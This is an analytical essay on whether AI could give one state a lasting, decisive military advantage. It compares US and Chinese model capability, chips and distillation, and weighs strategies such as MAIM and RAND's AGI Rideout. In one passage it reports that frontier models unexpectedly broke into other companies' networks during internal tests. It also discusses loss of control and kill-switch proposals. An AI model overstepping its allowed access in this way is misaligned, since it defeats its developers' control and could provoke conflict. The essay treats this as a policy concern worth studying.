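Faster planning makes less difference when most of an operation is spent moving and supplying troops. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that AI can cut decision times from days to minutes if armed forces replace their large traditional staffs with smaller ones. Armed forces are already experimenting with AI planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to draw up courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. But if a ground attack takes two days to plan and eight days to move and supply the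 troops, cutting the planning to ten minutes shortens the operation by only 20%, from ten days to about eight. An air campaign gains more, because aircraft can reach their targets within hours and planning takes up more of the total.

Fast machines also wear out or get shot down. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones by jamming them and hanging nets over roads. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so the rate at which factories replace losses would limit how much AGI could achieve. He adds that well-supplied defenders who use AI may become even harder to attack.

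His argument is strongest for a war between states with similar factories and only somewhat different AI. It is weaker if AI has already transformed production, because the side with billions of drones needn't worry much about replacing them. The coin toss is also less secure than it looks, because real commanders leave traces of their decisions in radio traffic, fuel deliveries and troop movements, and an AI that could interpret those traces would reveal which road was open.

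### Numbers against quality

RAND's study of future warfare, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), examines four contests that AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The study, as quoted by the MIT Security Studies Program, advises American forces to look for ways to use AI with "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means telling junior commanders what to achieve and letting them decide how.

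ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the study's example of quantity against quality. One side has 300 superb autonomous fighter jets, each able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost. The other has 950 cheaper drones, and the drones win. The result follows from a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War:

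fighting strength = quality × (number)²

The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 1 × 950², or 902,500. The number of aircraft is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The drones win, with about 300 surviving.

The model assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy from the start. If the aircraft meet a few at a time, each side's number counts only once towards its strength. The jets then have a strength of 2,700 against 950, and they win with about 190 left. Each drone also needs to cost less than a third as much as a jet, or the drones' owner could have bought more jets instead. The example explains why AI could favour cheap swarms, but it doesn't prove that they always win. A human pilot takes years to train, while a state can copy software into every drone it builds. According to Steckler, drones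 still need a good deal of help from pilots, so the shift from pilots to software is far from complete.

One of RAND's four recommendations, mass, could help a state gain a decisive advantage, because the state with the most factories could dominate its neighbours by outproducing them. The other three, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience, make such an advantage harder to gain, because they make an armed force harder to knock out in one blow and weaker states can use them too.

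### What AI has done in war so far

The war with Iran is the best evidence so far on what frontier models do for a major military power. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. The New Republic credits AI with making it possible to kill Iranian leaders so easily. Steckler describes most of the US military's current systems as narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

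The gains in speed were real, but the war went less well. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. Iran should have been a fairly easy opponent, because it has no nuclear weapons and a much weaker air force. But bombing alone has rarely forced governments to give in, so the failure may reflect the limits of bombing more than those of AI. Even a military that finds targets ten times as fast can run out of targets whose destruction would change the enemy's mind.

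AI also came close to causing a serious accident during the war. In the spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Intercept's account, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), relies on CNN's investigation.

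In *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, Torres (2026) summarises CNN's account of the error. An analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report and sent it out without checking it.

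CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. In October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), which summarises a Guardian essay, still described the episode as independently unverified. Its headline gives the wrong date, since the incident happened in the spring. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done. Boarding the ship would certainly have been dangerous, though Beijing might have settled for a protest. Given four sources, the basic story seems likely to be true, but not every detail is settled.

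If the account is right, better models alone might not prevent another such error. A more accurate chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but analysts would also trust it more and check it less. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that people tend both to mistrust machines and to trust them too much. An intelligence service that uses AI to write ten times as many reports will also send out ten times as many false ones, unless the error rate falls or more people check the reports.

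### From better AI to national power

A state can gain power from AI without fighting anyone. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and sets out five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
2. more influence over the world's information;
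3. new military capabilities;
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
5. political effects that follow from the others.

Stokes argues that none of these gives power automatically. A state has to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, which won't always be possible. For example, AGI might design an excellent torpedo that costs more than ten ordinary ones.

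Economic growth could matter most in the long run. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage this way, without attacking anyone. Suppose it starts with 25% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would have half of the world's output after about five years and 90% after about 14. But if the others also reached 30% growth two years after the leader, its share would rise only to about 35% and stay there. Forethought also considers growth that keeps speeding up, in which case a two-year delay would leave the others much further behind.

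RAND economists have modelled a leader and a follower that differ in technology, hardware and deployment. In their model, better technology makes AI easier to deploy, deployment teaches people how to improve it, and the profits pay for more hardware. A country with better models but too few chips or users could therefore lose its lead. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), also from RAND, gives a much more modest estimate than Aschenbrenner's. It estimates that using only AI that assists workers until 2045, and forgoing AI that acts on its own, would cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual output, or 6% to 14% of today's output each year for 20 years. A country with that much extra income could afford far larger armed forces, but its rivals would still have time to react.

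Experts disagree more about influence over information. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well an AI writes it, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. He thinks people who suspect foreign AI propaganda may resist more stubbornly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by Fearon, who takes the danger more seriously. He expects AGI to help small groups spread mass subversion and build biological weapons, which could weaken the leading state as easily as its rivals.

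AI can strengthen armed forces only after delays for testing, production and training, and stronger forces can't always achieve a state's political aims. The United States quickly defeated the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan but couldn't impose the political system it wanted. Weisiger points out that it didn't fail for lack of military strength, and better AI would have helped it in battles it was already winning.

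Losing control of AI could reduce a state's power, and so could political upheaval. An AI system that pursued its own goals might damage the country that built it. Stokes also recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, because job losses and social conflict may leave a state too divided to use its lead.

Beijing may be less interested in this contest than Washington assumes. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in China but isn't the guiding aim for developers there that it is in Silicon Valley. If Ding is right, China could benefit from focusing on using ordinary AI widely.

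### Who controls the best models?

The United States government doesn't own the models that an American lead depends on. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that private laboratories have the ability to develop new models and much of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses. It describes the laboratories as indispensable partners for states and powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. Klare's *AI Goes to War* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

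Its relationship with Anthropic then broke down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that decision two to one in September 2026. Anthropic asked for a rehearing the following month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A court in California had found in August that a parallel decision, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

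A general can't rely on a weapon that its supplier may restrict during a war, and a company that expects its model to make lethal mistakes has good reason to object. The dispute made it harder for the Pentagon to use some of the world's best models, only months after Central Command had relied on one of them in combat.

The Pentagon limited the damage by finding other suppliers. War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies that could supply its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The military therefore depends less on any one company, but it has more models to check and did not add enough staff, testing facilities or legal expertise to match.

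Even if every company cooperated, the strongest models may still be too hard to control. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. These disclosures, along with warnings from the laboratories' own staff, led to calls for new laws. The proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development altogether, which would leave the armed forces with the models they already had.

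A military AI model that broke into outside networks during an exercise might enter a rival's command system, and the rival could not know that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

The best model in a laboratory may therefore be more capable than any that a state's armed forces can use. If the companies can't control their strongest models, the military may have to fight with weaker ones, and a rival willing to take more risks could deploy its own best model sooner. But a state can benefit from a model without putting it on the battlefield. Unreleased models found the undisclosed weaknesses in encryption, and a laboratory could also use one to work on missile designs or new materials and have people check the results.

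## How long could one state stay ahead?

The best American AI models are about three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, judging by models that outsiders can test. That is long enough to matter for software-based operations such as cyberattacks, but much too short to matter for most weapons that take years to build. The real American lead may be longer, because companies keep their strongest models private and American companies own far more chips. But this lead is easier to lose than earlier technological leads, because a rival can train on a model's answers or steal the model itself.

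### How far behind is China?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had scored as high 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

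Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of only two months.

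The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. CAISI's results include the following:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |

The first two tests are so easy for both models that they leave little room for a gap. The last is CAISI's own unpublished test, so nobody could have trained a model on it. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

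Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford University published a figure of 2.7% for the gap in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was around 3% by October, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The gap surely didn't triple between April and May. A small gap in percentage points can also hide a large difference in error rates. On the science questions above, DeepSeek's model is only six points behind but makes 2.5 times as many mistakes.

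The measured gap also depends on release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve through each side's releases and measure the distance between the curves.

None of these methods can count models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's internal model from November scored well above its public ones. If American companies have their best models for three months before releasing anything as good, and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, a three-month gap between public models means an actual gap of six months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so the amount to add could be smaller.

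The gap in computing power is much wider. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 11%, measured by the electricity it draws. This measure probably overstates China's share, since its domestic chips tend to do less work per watt. The five largest American cloud companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

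Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a state with a sixth as many chips as its rival is in effect a year behind. Chinese models are less than a year behind, partly because training one model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. A chip shortage matters more when a state wants to run many copies of a model. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. A country with equally good models but a sixth as many chips could work on only a sixth as many problems of that size.

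### How rivals catch up

Some knowledge spreads because companies publish it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of its earlier model, Kimi K3, with a technical report and some of the software for running it. Moonshot claims the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. American companies can copy those ideas and have more chips to use them on, so the follower can help the leader by publishing. The leading American companies now keep most of their own training methods secret.

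Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Such hiring is legal and common. An experienced recruit knows which ideas tend to fail, which can save a laboratory months of experiments. There is no good public estimate of how much such hiring has contributed to China's progress.

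Theft can save more time. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief who took a finished model would not need to understand how its developers made it. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, or about 3 terabytes at one byte each. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transmit it in about seven hours.

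The most disputed route is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This spares the company much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like.

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

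China hit back the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

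Distillation is hard to stop while the leader sells access to its models. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem alone, so a few billion tokens spread over two years and many accounts would be easy to miss. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that American companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and have to balance prevention against easy access for customers.

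But distillation lets a rival copy only the answers that the stronger model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

### How fast hacking ability spread

Moonshot took 99 days to go from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the new model solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33% for the old one, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. A version trained without those cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts doubled the failures but left most of the improvement intact. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another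 open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test.

Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and independent tests of K3 showed a much larger gap with American models. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the strongest comparison models were able to run arbitrary code on 20 of the 41 on average, while K3 never did. Nobody has published results from the same tests for K3.1 Pro.

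The ability to find flaws seems to spread faster than the ability to exploit them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, though these are again the developer's own results. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to delay publishing its weights for two weeks. That is much shorter than the 90 days customarily allowed for repairing flaws.

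Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and every state gets the model at once. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. A state that can tolerate being five months behind could run about 45 times as many attempts on such tasks for the same money.

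Open-weight models have recently improved faster than closed ones by at least one measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. This is unlikely if much of their fast improvement comes from copying closed models, because they would have less to copy as the gap narrowed.

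### What could make the lead longer?

In November 2026 the United States began to block several of these routes at once. On the 16th it announced a rule to stop overseas data centres from supplying companies headquartered in China with computing power from advanced chips. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was already so short of computing power that it cut off long conversations with non-paying users. In *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the commentator Parekh (2026) describes simultaneous moves against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit.

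Chip controls widen a lead slowly. Suppose China starts six months behind and progresses 20% more slowly than the United States. It falls another 2.4 months behind each year, so it takes seven and a half years to fall two years behind. If it progresses half as fast as the United States, it falls two years behind in three years. The gap would grow much faster if the American companies' own AI were speeding up their research and China's were not.

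Logan Wright of the research firm Rhodium Group expects money to limit China's AI build-out more than chips do in the long run. Rhodium expects 13 large Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as the year before. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this, and that China's build-out is 15% to 20% the size of the American one. Investors could plausibly hold the companies back, but a government that feared military defeat could pay for the data centres itself.

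The number of Chinese competitors could work against the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that the United States has three companies at the frontier, while China has dozens of strong ones. Crippling one Chinese company wouldn't stop the others. But they all have to share China's limited supply of chips, and Beijing might have to concentrate the chips in a few laboratories to catch up.

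An American company could also keep its best model for internal use. Rivals couldn't distil it, and outsiders might not know how good it was. To catch up, rivals would have to steal it, hire people who had worked on it or make the same discoveries themselves. But the company would lose feedback from users, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead by training models directly on that feedback. The company would also lose the income it needs to buy more chips, so a government that wanted a long secret lead might have to pay for it.

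### What four years with the only atomic bombs achieved

The United States was once the only state with a weapon that seemed decisive. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and its monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Each took 39 men more than two days to assemble, and until the end of 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

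The first bombs helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet attack on Japanese forces contributed. After the war, the nuclear monopoly let the United States shrink its armed forces from about 12 million to 1.5 million while still promising to defend Western Europe. It probably also made Stalin more careful. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it, and he lifted the blockade after 11 months.

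But the American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin or imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe, and it did not stop the communists from winning the civil war in China. Most importantly, it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused.

American officers studied what would happen if the United States used its whole atomic arsenal. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and a 30–40% loss of industrial capacity, but not a Soviet surrender. It also thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. The United States could have threatened such an attack to stop the Soviet nuclear programme, as a few Americans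 urged, but doing so would have risked a world war that its planners did not expect the bombs to win.

The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1948 the CIA called mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, about four years after the first Soviet test actually took place.

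The United States kept its advantage after it lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory that matched the best American model might have enough chips to run only a fraction as many copies.

### How AI differs from the bomb

AI is much easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. It still took four years, because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. A state that stole a model's weights could run the model the same day in data centres it already had.

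AI can also help extend a lead by speeding up AI research, whereas owning 50 bombs did not make the next one easier to design.

The end of an AI lead is harder to detect than the end of the American nuclear monopoly. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test within five days. A laboratory can train a model without releasing anything an aircraft could detect, so the leader might believe it was still ahead long after its rival had caught up. The rival might also overestimate how far behind it was.

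The lead also belongs to companies, several of which are close to one another in capability. In 1945 the American government owned the atomic bombs and the factories that made them. Today at least two American companies have separately found weaknesses in encryption. Each has its own staff, customers and security problems, and a spy needs to succeed at only one of them.

### Is the lead long enough to use?

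If a rival reaches the same capability six months after the leader, and both then need five years to field the weapon, the leader still fields it six months earlier. That lead has some value, but the leader may have very few of the weapons when its rival starts to deploy its own.

The table shows how much of its planned force the leader would have by then. It assumes that both states take the same time to prepare and that the leader deploys at a steady rate. The deployment times are invented.

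| Capability | Time to deploy fully | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 49-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking software | 1 month | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Update for sonars already at sea | 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Radar satellites | 3 years | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| New sensor for a whole fleet | 5 years | 10% | 20% | 82% |
| Missile shield | 10 years | 5% | 10% | 41% |

A state with a six-month lead has a complete hacking capability to itself for five months. The same lead gives it only 5% of a missile shield, which would stop almost nothing. Even with a lead as long as the nuclear monopoly, it couldn't finish the shield before its rival began to deploy one.

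The table overstates the lead a state would get from weapons that take years to build, because a rival doesn't have to build the same thing. The rival may see satellites going up or factories expanding years before the weapons are ready, and it can use that time to build decoys or more missiles. Software gives less warning, because the leader can install it on machines it already owns and the rival may learn of it only after an attack.

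Software leads can also disappear faster. If the rival repairs the flaws an attack exploits, the attack stops working, even if the rival's models are still six months behind. The leader would have to break into the rival's networks during those months and gain something that lasts, such as stolen weapon designs or hidden access that survives the repairs. That would be a real first-mover advantage, but to turn it into control over a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to attack within the same few months, without being sure how long its lead would last.

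A nine-month lead is even less useful against submarines if the attack needs new hardware. The imagined magnetic sensor would take about ten years to reach the fleet, even with very good AI. The United States would have to stay ahead of China for most of that time, through many generations of models, and keep the design from being stolen.

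## How should states plan when the threshold is uncertain?

Nobody knows whether AI will give any state a decisive advantage, but governments have to decide now how fast to develop it, what to protect and what to tell their rivals. Going as fast as possible makes sense only if a government is fairly sure that the threshold is near and that its rivals won't react violently. Otherwise, it is better off staying close to the frontier, making itself hard to disarm and avoiding frightening its rivals into war.

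### Racing and sabotage

Aschenbrenner makes the plainest case for racing in Situational Awareness. If he is right that superintelligence is near and that even a short lead will be decisive, the United States has to build it first, because the survival of the free world depends on doing so.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei made the milder argument that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei never explains how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

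Rendall and colleagues describe three ways an AI race could go wrong: the United States could lose it, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. The danger of war may be greatest when one state is doing well in the race. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a state's growing confidence in winning could provoke extreme responses from the loser, possibly including nuclear ones. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a hint of this from RAND exercises in which participants advised a president during an AI crisis. Belief in a first-mover advantage pushed players towards aggressive choices, and players wanted a quick way to check whether the advantage was real.

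In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping the peace through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to get superintelligence for itself alone, which is meant to deter every state from trying. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically damaging data centres. The proposal assumes that a dangerous threshold exists, that other states can see a rival approaching it, and that they can still stop the rival at that point.

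RAND researchers doubt nearly all of this. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. It also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably prevent the attack, which gives everyone a reason to hurry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats these objections and adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

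Hundreds of targets are less of an obstacle to hacking than to bombing. Models are now so good at breaking into networks that a state might ruin a rival's training run without damaging a building. But this would only delay the rival. If each attack set the rival back three months, the attacker would have to succeed four times a year to keep the rival from advancing, and the rival would improve its defences after every attack.

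The lack of a visible threshold is a harder problem. Outsiders only know how good Anthropic's internal model from November is because the company published charts of its performance. A government deciding whether to attack might have only rumours to go on.

### Riding it out

RAND's main alternative is AGI Rideout. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to destroy and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Rivals would then gain less by attacking, and the United States would have less to fear from reaching AGI second.

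According to an anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the strategy would create a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses and a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures. The post also lists five assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller think a racing strategy depends on: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

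The blog post's main objection is that if the leader's AI improves itself fast enough, its lead will keep growing, countermeasures will always arrive too late, and riding out the transition will only postpone defeat. It also identifies a contradiction between RAND's claim that states can't reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI and the new intelligence centre's job of spotting dangerous AI capabilities early.

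The growing lead is a serious problem for the strategy, but the contradiction is less serious than it looks. A particular weapon, such as a fleet of radar satellites, is much easier to notice than a level of general intelligence. A false alarm from the centre would also do less harm, because the country would have built some decoys it didn't need, whereas a false alarm under MAIM could start a war.

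Mazarr proposes a related approach, "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse and harden its data centres in case the other broke its promise. The United States would also keep investing in AI so that it never fell far behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, unevenly across different fields, so he expects no single moment when one state could dominate the other. He wrote this early in 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He also concedes that a single clear threshold could change both sides' calculations.

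The least urgent of these strategies treats AI competition as a marathon. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that Washington is preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is to spread AI widely. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, would judge countries by their net benefits from AI, meaning the gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that handles accidents well could beat one with better models.

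Ding's history of earlier technologies supports this view, but the strategy fails badly if a decisive threshold exists and is close. If a rival gets superintelligence in 2028, a strategy that would have American hospitals and factories using AI very well by 2040 won't help much.

### Can a state promise not to use its lead?

A state that expects to pull ahead could try to convince its rivals that it won't use its lead to crush them. Patell and Guest give two reasons why rivals might not believe this. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The government might also change, or the same officials might change their minds when domination became possible.

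Many ordinary signals of good faith fail because a government seeking dominance could send them too. Suppose the United States spent a huge sum to show that its intentions were peaceful. A government that secretly planned to dominate the others would spend the same sum, because it had even more to gain from not being attacked in the meantime. A public promise has a similar weakness. Breaking it would damage America's reputation, but a country may not need a good reputation once it dominates the world.

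Patell and Guest think a deposit in escrow would work better, since the United States would lose the money only if it broke its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. But developers can't yet make models follow such rules with complete reliability, and a rival would have to be sure that the United States had no secret model without them.

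Partial reassurance may be enough to keep a rival from starting a war. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to crush the rival. The rival's estimated chance of being crushed is 10%. If American restraint lowers the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way from 50% to 20%, the overall risk falls to 4%, which may be too low to justify a war.

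CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" more broadly, to mean a policy of fewer military commitments and more investment at home. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI matters only if it threatens the American homeland, which nuclear deterrence protects. This argument is a good reason to stay calm as long as deterrence works, but it is little help if AI undoes deterrence, which is the case that worries people most.

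### Slowing down together

Amodei also wants to slow down, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that American companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

If the United States waited and China didn't, the American lead would shrink by two or three months each time, and that lead may be only three to nine months long. It might shrink by less, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. Still, the United States couldn't wait many times without an agreement.

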